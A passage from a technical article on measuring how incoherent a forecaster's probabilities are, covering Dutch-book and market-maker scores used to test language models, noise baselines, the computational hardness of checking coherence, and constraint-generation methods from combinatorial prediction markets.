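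Another option is to limit each bet to a stake of 1 without limiting the total. In the third step of the proof, the bettor then stakes 1 on every statement against a known weighting and earns the sum of all the gaps. The guaranteed profit therefore equals the smallest total adjustment that makes the credences coherent, as De Bona and Finger (2015) showed in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*. On this measure, one rain contradiction scores 0.2 and the two together score 0.4. The philosopher Julia Staffel prefers it for measuring how irrational a person is. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) builds on it and describes a family of such measures, each the smallest distance from the stated credences to coherent ones under some definition of distance.

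| Credences | Largest adjustment | Total adjustment | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 in a statement and its negation | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 in a statement and its negation | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 in each of three runners, one of whom will win | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.289 |
| The host's six credences | 0.083 | 0.500 | 0.204 |

The credences about the race are twice as incoherent as the host's when measured by the largest adjustment, but equally incoherent when measured by the total adjustment. The host's error is the same size but involves six statements instead of three, so each credence needs a smaller adjustment.

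An older proposal, from *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998), divides a bookmaker's sure loss by the amount that either the bookmaker or the gambler has to put up. The choice between these two amounts can change which set of bets has the higher rate, as in a race from their 1999 paper *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*. Suppose the bookmaker's credences in three runners are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. If the gambler sells the bookmaker a $1 bet on each runner, the gambler's sure profit is $0.50, and the gambler has to put up $0.40, $0.30 and $0.80. The rate of profit is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. If the gambler leaves out the third runner, the sure profit falls to $0.30, but the gambler puts up only $0.70, so the rate rises to 3/7. Relative to the bookmaker's money, however, the rate is higher with all three bets (0.5/1.5) than with two (0.3/1.3).

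With so many candidates, researchers in probabilistic logic have asked what any measure of incoherence should satisfy. Three requirements look reasonable:

- Consistency: the measure is zero for coherent credences and only for those.
- Continuity: a tiny change in a credence makes only a tiny change in the measure.
- Independence: removing a credence that plays no part in any minimal conflict leaves the measure unchanged. A minimal conflict is an incoherent set that becomes coherent if any one of its members is removed.

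De Bona and Finger proved that no measure satisfies all three. Suppose the credences that each of three runners will win a race are 0.51, 0.51 and 0.3. The first two conflict because they add up to 1.02, but the third is compatible with either of them, so the only minimal conflict is between the first two. By independence, the score must be the same as for 0.51 and 0.51 alone. As both are lowered towards 0.5, the conflict between them vanishes, so by continuity the score for 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 must be zero. But those credences add up to 1.3, so they are incoherent and their score should be above zero.

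Independence is the requirement to give up, because the third credence matters to any sensible repair. Finger (2016), in *Practical Reasoning, Inconsitency and Modelling*, describes a weaker version that applies only to credences that every minimal repair would leave unchanged. Infinitely many measures satisfy this version together with the other two requirements. The result also counts against scoring a model by its number of minimal conflicts, since the count jumps from zero to one however small the error is.

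### A market maker that changes its prices

Every distance in the table is the same for (0.5, 0.6) as for (0.89, 0.01), since both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. But the second disagreement would matter far more to someone insuring against the statement being false. The two answers in the first pair imply a 50% and a 60% chance of that, while those in the second imply 11% and 1%.

Paleka and colleagues use a measure that separates the two cases. They replace the cap on stakes with an imagined market maker that raises a price as people buy and lowers it as they sell, following economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). A bettor who moves the price of a statement from f to p earns log p − log f if the statement is true and log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) if it is false, using natural logarithms. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices for all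 the statements in a check.

Take a credence f in a statement and g in its negation. The bettor moves the prices to p and 1 − p, and earns

- 2 log p − log f − log(1 − g) if the statement is true
- 2 log(1 − p) − log(1 − f) − log g if it is false

Raising p increases the first and lowers the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where they are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives

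V = −2 log(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

For (0.5, 0.6), the bettor moves the prices to about 0.449 and 0.551 and earns 0.010. For (0.89, 0.01), the new prices are about 0.966 and 0.034, and the profit is 0.057, more than five times as much. The profit shrinks faster than the error. For (0.5, 0.51), the error is a tenth of that for (0.5, 0.6), but the profit is 0.0001, a hundredth as much. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01, roughly the profit for (0.5, 0.6). Any pass rate depends on this choice of threshold.

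The product rule for conditional probability has a similar formula. If a is the product P(A) × P(B given A) and c is the stated credence in "A and B", the score is

V = −2 log(√(ac) + √((1 − a)(1 − c)))

The market maker cancels the conditional bet if A is false. The forecaster who answers 50% to everything has a = 0.25 and c = 0.5, and scores 0.069. Most of the other checks have no convenient formula, so Paleka and colleagues calculate their scores numerically. They can add up scores from different checks because every score is a profit from the same kind of market. Fluri and colleagues had used a separate measure for each rule, so they could not do this.

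This measure, too, is a kind of distance from the marginal polytope. Kroer and colleagues show that for a broad class of market makers, the largest profit a bettor can guarantee equals the Bregman divergence from the current prices to the nearest coherent ones. A Bregman divergence generalises squared distance and need not be the same in both directions. With a separate logarithmic market for each statement, the divergence between coherent prices μ and stated credences f is

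Σᵢ [μᵢ log(μᵢ/fᵢ) + (1 − μᵢ) log((1 − μᵢ)/(1 − fᵢ))]

### The accuracy that incoherence costs

The same geometry explains why, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better on every atom. Predd and colleagues proved this dominance theorem for proper scoring rules, meaning those that reward honest reporting.

Replacing an incoherent forecast f with g, the nearest point of the marginal polytope, lowers the summed squared error on every atom by at least the squared distance from f to g. Each atom is a corner of the polytope, and a forecast's summed squared error on that atom is its squared distance from the corner. Because the polytope is convex, the lines from g to f and from g to any corner v meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from f to v is then at least the squared distance from f to g plus the squared distance from g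 to v. For other proper scores, a Bregman divergence replaces squared distance and satisfies the same inequality.

For credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a statement and its negation, the nearest coherent pair is 0.45 and 0.55.

| | Statement true | Statement false |
|---|---|---|
| Summed squared error of (0.5, 0.6) | 0.610 | 0.410 |
| Summed squared error of (0.45, 0.55) | 0.605 | 0.405 |
| Improvement | 0.005 | 0.005 |

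The gain is certain, but it is only about 1% of the total error. The gain is larger for the host's six credences, where moving each by 1/12 lowers the summed squared error by at least 6/144, or about 0.042.

If the score is logarithmic instead, the guaranteed improvement equals the profit in Paleka and colleagues' market. Moving (0.5, 0.6) to (0.449, 0.551) improves the summed log score by 0.010 whether the statement is true or false. The market measure can therefore be understood without reference to betting, as the amount of accuracy a forecaster could have gained regardless of the outcome.

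The theorem depends on the scoring rule. Absolute error is not proper, since a person with a credence of 0.6 lowers their expected error by reporting 0.65. Under absolute error, credences of 0.5 in a statement and 0.6 in its negation have a total error of 1.1 if the statement is true and 0.9 if it is false. A coherent pair can match these totals but can't lower both. However, the score doesn't have to be a sum over separate statements. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) discusses later proofs that need much weaker conditions.

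### Random noise and long lists

None of these measures can be negative, so random errors in a model's answers never cancel out in the score. Suppose a model's answers to a statement and to its negation each average 0.5 but vary independently and normally from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average answers are perfectly coherent, but the two answers in a single pair rarely add up to exactly 1, so the mean arbitrage profit is 0.028.

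Testing more pairs raises the bettor's profit even when the model is no less coherent in any useful sense. With seven unrelated pairs of this kind, the bettor can put the whole stake on the pair with the largest error, which raises the mean profit from 0.056 to about 0.061. If the limit is on each bet instead of the total, the bettor can exploit all seven pairs, and the mean profit rises sevenfold to 0.39.

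Even without noise, adding a statement can't lower the arbitrage profit, since the bettor can ignore it, but it may not raise the profit either. De Bona and Staffel explain that an incoherent believer can form new credences without becoming more incoherent, for example by taking them from the nearest coherent probability distribution. So a higher score on a longer list may mean that the model handles the added statements badly, or only that the bettor has more errors to choose from. To separate these explanations, Andrews and Sarkar compared lists of eight statements, some with an extra equation linking the credences, and found higher profits on the more closely linked lists.

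The frequentist measure of Paleka and colleagues builds an allowance for noise into the score. They imagine a forecaster who has a perfect simulator of the world, runs it n times, and reports the fraction of runs in which a statement is true. For a statement with probability p, that fraction has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The measure divides the error by the amount of noise one would expect. For a credence f in a statement and g in its negation, it is

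v = |f + g − 1| / √(f(1 − f) + g(1 − g) + 0.001)

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. The pair (0.5, 0.6) scores 0.143 and (0.89, 0.01) scores 0.303, because a simulation would vary much less for probabilities near 0 or 1. The check fails if v exceeds 0.129, which is 2.58 standard deviations for a forecaster who runs the simulator 400 times. A pair of 0.5 and 0.59 just passes, at 0.128. But the 400 runs are an assumption that Paleka and colleagues chose to match the threshold of their market measure. They did not estimate how much any particular model varies, so a steady model and an erratic one get the same allowance.

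A better baseline uses the model's own variation. The tester asks every question several times, in a new conversation each time, records how much the answers vary, and finds the coherent credences nearest to the average answers. The tester then generates many artificial sets of answers by adding random errors of the observed size to those credences, and scores each set on the same list of statements with the same measure. The average score is what a coherent but equally noisy model would get. Because the artificial answers cover the full list, the baseline includes the extra profit that noise generates on longer lists. Li and colleagues' estimate for a coherent system as variable as Jev is a baseline of this type.

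The artificial answers should start near the model's own credences, because the gap between two credences affects how often noise reverses their order. Ordinary noise will almost never reverse the order if a statement has a credence of 0.2 and one of its consequences has 0.8, but it will do so half the time if both are at 0.5. The repeats also have to include the model's reasoning, which Smolin and Wilder found to be a large source of variation.

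Subtracting the baseline from the arbitrage score can understate a real error. Suppose the average answers in the earlier example were 0.55 and 0.55, a real error worth 0.05 in arbitrage profit. With the same noise, the mean score would be about 0.052, and subtracting the baseline of 0.028 would leave 0.024, less than half of the real error. Subtraction works better with the logarithmic measure, which for credences near 0.5 is close to the square of the difference between their sum and 1. When independent noise is added to a real error, the average square of the total is the square of the error plus the average square of the noise. The mean score would be about 0.015 and the baseline 0.005, which leaves the correct 0.010.

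Averaging the answers before scoring them avoids most of the problem. Because the arbitrage profit is convex, the profit against the averaged answers is never more than the average of the profits against each set. Averaging five independent runs cuts the noise by a factor of √5, which lowers the baseline in the first example from 0.028 to 0.013, while a persistent error stays the same size. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests of GPT-OSS-120B, averaging made only a modest difference because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

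The duality result gives an upper bound on the incoherence that rounding can cause, so there is no need to simulate it. If a model rounds coherent credences to four decimal places, each answer is within 0.00005 of the original credence, so the arbitrage profit is at most 0.00005. Rounding to the nearest tenth can produce a profit of up to 0.05, the same as from credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a statement and its negation.

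## Why complete checking is computationally hard

The linear program for the arbitrage profit has one constraint for each atom, which is far too many for a list built from fifty basic statements. Whether a cleverer method could avoid going through the atoms depends on what one wants to know:

- Deciding coherence means finding out whether any probability distribution could produce a given list of credences.
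- Finding a Dutch book means finding bets against the list that make a profit on every atom.
- Pricing means keeping one probability distribution over all the atoms and calculating the probability of any statement from it on request.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Nobody knows an efficient method for any of these three problems in general. Pricing, in the form that prediction markets use, is the hardest of the three, but a tester doesn't need it.

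### Probabilistic satisfiability

In 1854, George Boole posed the problem of deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent. Others rediscovered it several times before the computer scientist Nils Nilsson introduced it to AI researchers in 1986. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988), whose title is now the name of the problem, includes one of Nilsson's examples. If A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.3, can "if A then B" have probability 0.6? It cannot, because in logic "if A then B" means "not A, or B". "Not A" has probability 0.2 and B has probability 0.3, so the probability that at least one of them is true is at most 0.5.

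The satisfiability problem, SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some atom makes every statement on a list true. It is the special case of checking coherence in which every credence is 1, because all the weight must then lie on atoms where every statement is true. An efficient test of coherence would therefore also solve SAT efficiently. The statements in SAT are usually clauses, which join literals with "or". A literal is a basic statement or its negation. In 3-SAT, each clause has three literals.

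3-SAT is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose yes-answers have short, quickly checked proofs. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to it, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Either all of them can be solved efficiently or none can, and the question of which is true, known as P versus NP, is still open.

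For SAT, the short proof of a yes-answer is a single atom. A proof of coherence is a distribution over atoms, and Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that m coherent credences never need one with positive weight on more than m + 1 of the 2ⁿ atoms. Each credence gives one equation for the weights, and the requirement that the weights sum to 1 gives another. If more than m + 1 atoms have positive weight, there are more weights than equations, so one can shift weight among these atoms without changing any credence or the total. Continuing the shift eventually reduces one atom's weight to zero, and that atom can be dropped. Repeating this leaves at most m + 1 atoms.

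Suppose a model gives credences in the 50 state results of a US presidential election and in 30 combinations of them. If the 80 credences are coherent, a table of 81 atoms and their weights proves it, and anyone can check the proof by adding up the weights.

No one has found a short proof of incoherence that works in every case. A Dutch book needs only one stake for each statement, but checking it means confirming that it makes a profit on every atom. This is easy when the bets involve few basic statements, as with probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain, so a failed consistency check is always a short proof of incoherence. But a contradiction may involve hundreds of statements without showing up in any small group of them.

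### Why short statements don't help

SAT is easy when each clause has only two literals. The clause "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, so a program can try a value for one statement and follow the consequences. But Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that deciding coherence is NP-complete even for clauses this short.

Their proof uses map colouring. Deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbours match is an NP-complete problem (in its general form, "neighbours" may be any chosen pairs). For each country, write down three basic statements: it is red, it is green, it is blue. Then assign these credences:

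- ⅓ in each of the three statements
- 1 in "not red or not green", and likewise for the other two pairs of colours, so that no country has two colours
- 1 in "these two neighbours are not both red" for every border, and likewise for green and blue

These credences are coherent exactly when three colours are enough. If a colouring exists, rotating its colours gives two more, and a weight of ⅓ on each of the three colourings produces every credence on the list. Conversely, suppose some distribution produces the credences. A country never has two colours, and its chances of being red, green and blue add up to 1, so it has exactly one colour on every atom with positive weight. Neighbours never share a colour on those atoms, so each of them is a valid colouring. The credences of ⅓ replace the clause "red or green or blue", which has three literals.

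For example, Nevada and the five states around it can't be coloured with three colours so that neighbouring states always differ. The five surrounding states form a ring, so if Nevada is red, they would have to alternate between green and blue, which is impossible around a ring of five. The construction gives 66 credences in statements built from 18 basic ones, and together these credences are incoherent. But if we leave out all the credences about any one of the six states, the rest are coherent, because three colours are enough for the remaining five states.

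There is a Dutch book against the full list. An opponent sells the believer two bets that Nevada is red and one bet on each of its five neighbours being red. Each bet pays $1 and costs $⅓, so the opponent collects 7 × $⅓ ≈ $2.33. If no two bordering states are both red, the opponent pays out at most $2, because either Nevada is red and none of its neighbours are, or Nevada is not red and at most two of its neighbours are. To cover the other atoms, the opponent also sells ten $1 bets, one for each border, that the two states are not both red. The believer pays the full $1 for each because they are certain of these statements. The opponent gains $1 from each of these bets whose two states are both red, so the total profit is at least $0.33 on all 262,144 atoms.

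Deciding coherence is still NP-complete when the list contains only credences in basic statements and conditional credences between pairs of them. The same proof applies, because certainty that two neighbours are not both red is the same as a credence of zero in one being red given that the other is.

### Easy and hard lists

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many lists are easy to check. The method of Georgakopoulos and colleagues is efficient if each clause has at most two literals and the lines drawn between basic statements that share a clause form a tree, with no loops. A tester could use it for a chain of events, such as rain that may delay a train and a delay that may make someone miss a meeting, as long as each question concerns only one link. However, their bound on the running time grows slightly faster than the sixth power of the number of basic statements, so doubling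 that number could multiply the time by more than 64.

In *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, a later paper with the same main title, Finger and De Bona tested how hard randomly generated lists are to check. Each list had 150 basic statements, credences in 12 of them, and some three-literal clauses that had to hold with certainty. They generated 200 lists for each ratio of clauses to basic statements. Nearly every list was coherent when there were few clauses and incoherent when there were many, and in both cases their program usually decided quickly. The hard lists were concentrated around 3.9 clauses per basic statement, where coherent and incoherent lists were about equally common. Ordinary 3-SAT has a similar transition at about 4.3.

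Away from the transition, the program could handle much larger problems. It took 0.76 seconds to find a distribution for a list with 400 basic statements, 400 clauses and 50 credences, although such a list has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible atoms. An incoherent list with 200 basic statements, 800 clauses and 100 credences took 29.4 seconds. When Finger and De Bona instead translated the whole problem into SAT, they could barely handle six credences near the transition.

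The questions testers ask language models are not random clauses, so the figure of 3.9 doesn't apply to them. The experiment still shows a drawback of choosing statements with few logical links. Such a list is quick to check, but almost any credences in the basic statements will be coherent, so a model gets little credit for passing.

### Finding a Dutch book

Finding a Dutch book, or correctly reporting that there is none, is at least as hard as deciding whether the credences are coherent, because either result settles that question. Calculating the arbitrage profit is also at least as hard, because the profit is zero exactly when the credences are coherent.

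Georgakopoulos and colleagues traced the difficulty to one step, finding the atom on which a bettor's chosen bets do worst. This is a version of MAXSAT, the problem of finding the atom on which the true clauses have the largest total weight. If MAXSAT could be solved quickly, one could start from a trial set of bets, find the atom on which it fails, adjust the bets and try again. About m² log m rounds are enough for m credences, without listing every atom. But MAXSAT is itself NP-complete, even with two literals in each clause.

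Researchers on prediction markets met the same problem when studying how to match orders. An auctioneer collects orders to buy and sell bets, and looks for a combination that loses no money whatever happens. If we treat each of a model's credences as an offer both to buy and to sell at that price, a match with a guaranteed profit is a Dutch book. Chen and colleagues report that Fortnow and others studied matching for bets on logical combinations of events, and found that its difficulty depends on whether the auctioneer may fill part of an order.

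If the auctioneer may do so, matching is co-NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose no-answers have short proofs. This agrees with the result on coherence, since "no match" corresponds to "coherent". A short proof that no match exists consists of a few weighted atoms under which no order gives the auctioneer a positive average profit.

If every order is all-or-nothing, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which complexity theorists believe is harder still. Suppose one trader wants four $1 bets on rain at $0.60 each and another wants two on no rain at the same price. An auctioneer who fills both orders completely collects $3.60 but pays out $4 if it rains. Filling half of the first order and all of the second brings in $2.40 and pays out $2 whether or not it rains. All-or-nothing orders rule this out, so the auctioneer has to search through combinations of whole orders and check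 each one against every atom. A tester's imaginary bets can be any size, so this result does not apply to testing a model.

Fortnow and others also found that the problem is easy when every bet is either on a disjunction without negations, such as "the Democrat wins Ohio or Florida", or on the negation of a single event, such as "the Democrat does not win Texas".

### Pricing every statement from one distribution

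A combinatorial prediction market with an automated market maker has to quote a price for any bet at any time. Under Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), the market maker keeps track of q_ω, the number of shares that traders hold in each atom ω. A share pays $1 if that atom turns out to be the true one. The cost function is

C(q) = b log Σ_ω exp(q_ω / b)

and the price of a share in atom ω is

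p_ω = exp(q_ω / b) / Σ_τ exp(q_τ / b)

where the sums run over all the atoms and a larger b makes prices move more slowly. A trader who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). A share in a compound statement is a bundle of one share in every atom where the statement is true, and its price is the sum of their prices.

For their measure of language models, Paleka and colleagues imagine a separate market of this kind for each statement, so the prices can contradict each other. A single market over all the atoms always has coherent prices, and it doesn't need a larger subsidy. If it starts with no shares sold, it can lose at most b times the logarithm of the number of atoms. With N basic statements this is Nb log 2, the same as for N separate markets. But the sums are hard to calculate, because they have about 10¹⁵ terms for fifty basic statements.

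Chen and colleagues proved in 2008 that calculating the prices is #P-hard, even if traders may bet only on disjunctions of two literals. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem, so there is probably no general shortcut. Their proof shows how to use the prices to count the atoms that satisfy a list of two-literal clauses. This counting problem, #2-SAT, is #P-hard even though it is easy to decide whether a solution exists.

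Take N basic statements and k clauses. Give each atom the weight exp(q_ω / b), which is 1 before anyone has traded. Then buy b log 2^N shares in each clause in turn. Each purchase multiplies the weight of every atom where that clause is true by 2^N. With two basic statements the factor is 4, and two purchases have these effects:

| Atom | Start | After buying "A or B" | After also buying "not A, or B" |
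|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| A only | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B only | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 13 | 40 |

After k purchases, an atom that satisfies every clause has weight 2^(kN), and any other atom has at most 2^((k−1)N). If a solution exists, the other atoms together therefore weigh less than one solution, so dividing the total weight by 2^(kN) and rounding down gives the number of solutions. For the single clause "A or B", 13/4 = 3.25 rounds down to 3, the number of atoms that satisfy it. For both clauses, 40/16 = 2.5 rounds down to 2, and the solutions are the two atoms where B is true.

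The market maker quotes prices and not totals, but the price of a clause just before and just after its purchase reveals how the total has changed:

new total = 2^N × old total × (price before / price after)

Before the first purchase, "A or B" is true on three of four equally weighted atoms, so it costs 3/4. After the purchase, it costs 12/13. The formula gives 4 × 4 × (3/4)/(12/13) = 13, as in the table. Anyone who could calculate LMSR prices efficiently could therefore count solutions efficiently.

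Rounding down can give the wrong answer when no solution exists. The four clauses "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B" cannot all be true, but each atom satisfies exactly three of them. The total is 4 × 4³ = 256, and dividing by 4⁴ gives 1 instead of 0. The theorem still holds, because an ordinary 2-SAT program can quickly identify lists without solutions beforehand.

The result also covers conjunctions of two events, since buying "A and B" is equivalent to selling "not A or not B". A theorem by Seinosuke Toda implies that an efficient algorithm for any #P-hard problem could be used to efficiently solve every problem in a large family that includes all of NP and the all-or-nothing matching problem.

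### Which result applies to a tester

Checking coherence can be much easier than LMSR pricing, because a tester only has to decide whether some distribution fits the credences, whereas an LMSR market maker has to calculate prices from one particular distribution. For example, ten horses can finish a race in 3,628,800 orders. Suppose a model gives a credence for each horse finishing in each position, which makes a ten-by-ten table. A theorem by Garrett Birkhoff implies that these credences are coherent exactly when none is negative and every row and column adds up to 1, so a tester only has to check for negative entries and calculate 20 sums. Chen and colleagues proved that LMSR pricing is #P-hard for the same statements. For bets on whether one horse beats another, matching traders' orders is also NP-hard.

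The NP-completeness of deciding coherence therefore limits a tester, while the #P-hardness of pricing limits someone who wants to run an LMSR market. Even with the second result, some distributions are still easy to use. In the election example, one can find the probability of any further statement about the states by adding up the weights of at most 81 atoms in the table. These probabilities would be coherent but often absurd, because the table gives no weight to any combination of state results outside those 81.

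### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

An NP-complete problem might not take exponential time, even if no efficient method for it exists. The time could grow like 2^√n, which is about a thousand for n = 100, whereas 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. Many arguments that NP-complete problems need exponential time rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n basic statements needs time 2^(cn).

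In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), another post by Fortnow, gives the running time of the new algorithm for n basic statements and m clauses of any fixed length as

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm with the same consequence, which an internal Anthropic model found independently.

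Since the refutation, one can no longer argue that deciding coherence takes exponential time on the grounds that 3-SAT is a special case of it, though it may still take exponential time. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, since translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. Finger and De Bona's translation of a list with k credences needs on the order of k³ log k variables. If there are about as many credences as basic statements, going through all the atoms would be faster than using the new algorithm on the translation.

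The link to MAXSAT doesn't yield a faster general test either. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) shows that an algorithm can find the largest number of three-literal clauses that can be true together in time that grows less than exponentially with the number of clauses. But this result treats every clause equally, and testing coherence through MAXSAT requires clauses with different weights.

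Both new algorithms also count solutions. OpenAI's counts them for clauses of any fixed length, so it covers the two-literal counting problem that Chen and colleagues used. That problem remains #P-hard, but it can now be solved in less than exponential time. Faster counting does not make LMSR pricing faster, because the 2008 proof reduces counting to pricing, not the reverse.

A weaker assumption could replace ETH in many of these arguments. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves SAT on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it, because n log log n / √log n eventually exceeds n to any power below 1. Since SAT is a special case of deciding coherence, the same limit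 would apply to deciding coherence. Brunner and colleagues also derive a similar limit for two-literal counting from a counting version of the hypothesis.

The new algorithms have no practical use for testing a model. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the running time above simply tries every atom unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Majdoddin improved Anthropic's algorithm, but for counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, it would still beat the best earlier methods only when the formula has at least about 2⁴²⁰ clauses. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a standard technique in practical SAT programs.

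The NP-completeness and #P-hardness results still hold, because their proofs use translations between problems and do not assume ETH. In December 2026, Fortnow wrote that he did not expect to see a proof that P ≠ NP in his lifetime. He also noted that such a proof would not rule out SAT programs that work well on the problems people want to solve.

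## Approximate checking with methods from combinatorial markets

Designers of combinatorial prediction markets worked around these limits before anyone tested a language model for coherence, and a tester can borrow their methods. The model's credences take the place of the market's prices, and the tester takes the place of the arbitrageur, a trader who looks for bets that profit whatever happens. The match is close. Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010) proved in *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making* that if a market maker's prices can express any belief and never allow a sure profit, then under mild conditions the possible prices are exactly the points of the marginal polytope, the set of coherent credences.

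A market maker has a limited subsidy to protect and must quote each new price within seconds. Someone testing a language model has no money at risk and can let a program run overnight, or stop it early and report a range for the amount of incoherence. But a market operator usually defines the bets and so knows how they relate, while a tester who collects a model's answers to ordinary questions must first work out which statements imply or exclude others.

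### Finding the logical relations

Even real markets sometimes lack this information. On the betting site Polymarket, people may bet on who will win a football match in one market and on the winning margin in another. "Team A wins by at least two goals" implies "Team A wins", but nothing on the site forces the two prices to be consistent. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for such links. Two markets with n and m possible results are independent if all n × m combinations can happen, and dependent if some cannot. There were too many markets to compare every pair, so they kept pairs that were close in date and topic, used a language model to extract the logical dependencies, and validated the procedure with expert input. They estimate that traders made about $40 million in a year from inconsistent prices, within single markets and across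 related ones.

A relation that looks certain can still fail. Polymarket's rules for the 2024 World Blitz chess championship allowed only one winner, but Saguillo and colleagues note that Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi shared the title. A tester who relied on the same rule would have called a model incoherent for giving the two players probabilities that summed to more than 1, even if the model had allowed for a shared title. The methods below prove incoherence only relative to the relations the tester supplies.

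### Constraint generation

Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012), in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, avoid the sum over all atoms by splitting a large market into many small ones. Their market maker works as follows:

1. Price each small group of statements separately with its own LMSR. A group might contain a statement and its negation, or the four combinations of A and B.
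2. After a trade, search for an inequality that all coherent prices satisfy and the current prices violate.
3. Buy the bundle of bets that profits from the violation, which moves the prices towards satisfying the inequality.
4. Go back to step 2, as time allows.

The market maker thus acts as its own arbitrageur, and each sure profit lowers its maximum possible loss. Pricing stays fast because the search for arbitrage runs separately. A tester needs only the search, since the aim is to measure the model's credences, not change them.

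Some of the inequalities are local and simply tie a conjunction to its parts. Two further kinds limit the probability that at least one statement on a list is true. The clique inequality gives a lower limit:

P(at least one) ≥ Σ P(Aᵢ) − Σ P(Aᵢ and Aⱼ)

where the second sum covers every pair. It catches the host with three guests, whose credences pass every check on a single pair but put the right side at 1.5.

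A violated inequality also gives a minimum for the arbitrage profit. If the credences miss the inequality by v, a bettor who divides the total stake among the statements in proportion to their coefficients is sure to earn at least v divided by the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The host's six credences miss by 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5/6 = 1/12, which is also the exact profit.

The spanning-tree inequality gives an upper limit. It subtracts only enough pairs to connect all the statements without forming a loop:

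P(at least one) ≤ Σ P(Aᵢ) − Σ P(Aᵢ and Aⱼ), over the pairs in the tree

This is valid because the tree has at most k − 1 links between any k statements that are true on an atom, so the right side is at least 1 there.

The two limits work best together. Suppose a model gives A, B and C a credence of 0.5 each, "A and B" and "B and C" 0.4 each, and "A and C" 0.3. The tree that links A to B and B to C gives an upper limit of 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. The clique inequality gives a lower limit of only 0.4 when applied to all three statements, but 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 when applied to just A and C. The credence in "A or B or C" must therefore be exactly 0.7, whereas the credences in A, B and C alone would allow anything from 0.5 to 1.

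The number of inequalities grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a short list, a program can try every subset in the clique inequality. For longer lists, Dudík and colleagues use an approximate search for the subset that gives the highest lower limit. The best tree is a maximum spanning tree, which standard algorithms find quickly.

### What a passed test leaves open

Together, these inequalities define a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains the marginal polytope. Credences that violate any of the inequalities are outside the polytope and therefore incoherent, but credences that satisfy them all may still be incoherent.

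Suppose a host now gives each of five guests a 50% chance of coming, and each of the ten pairs an 18% chance of both coming. All the clique inequalities hold, since the highest lower limit, from any three guests, is 1.5 − 0.54 = 0.96, which is less than 1. The credences about any four guests and their pairs are coherent, but the full list is not. On average, 2.5 guests come. Since only a whole number of guests can come on a given evening, the average number of pairs is lowest if two guests come half the time and three come the other half. That average is (1 + 3)/2 = 2 pairs, but the host's credences imply an average of only 10 × 0.18 = 1.8.

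One more inequality detects this case. Any n guests form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is never less than 2n − 3. The pair credences must therefore add up to at least twice the sum of the single credences, minus 3. Here they fall short by 0.2, and the coefficients add up to 20, so the arbitrage profit is at least 0.01. A tester could add this inequality to the search, but longer lists would still have contradictions that no inequality in the collection detects.

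### Two tests on US elections

Dudík and colleagues tested their market maker on 365,997 probability judgements that some 16,000 people had made before the 2008 US presidential election. The judgements concerned single states and combinations of two or three, such as a Democratic win in both Ohio and Florida. For each judgement, a simulated trader with a fixed budget bought until the price reached the judged probability or the money ran out. They then scored the final prices against the actual results.

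A smaller set of 33,147 judgements covered ten states, which have 1,024 atoms, few enough to compare constraint generation with a full LMSR. Constraint generation had the best Brier score and came close to the full LMSR on the logarithmic score. It also beat separate markets with no links between them, except when budgets were very small. Clique and tree inequalities each helped, but only the combination was competitive with the full LMSR. With all fifty states, the full LMSR could not run, and constraint generation again beat separate markets. For combinations of exactly two states, however, the local inequalities did better without the clique and tree inequalities.

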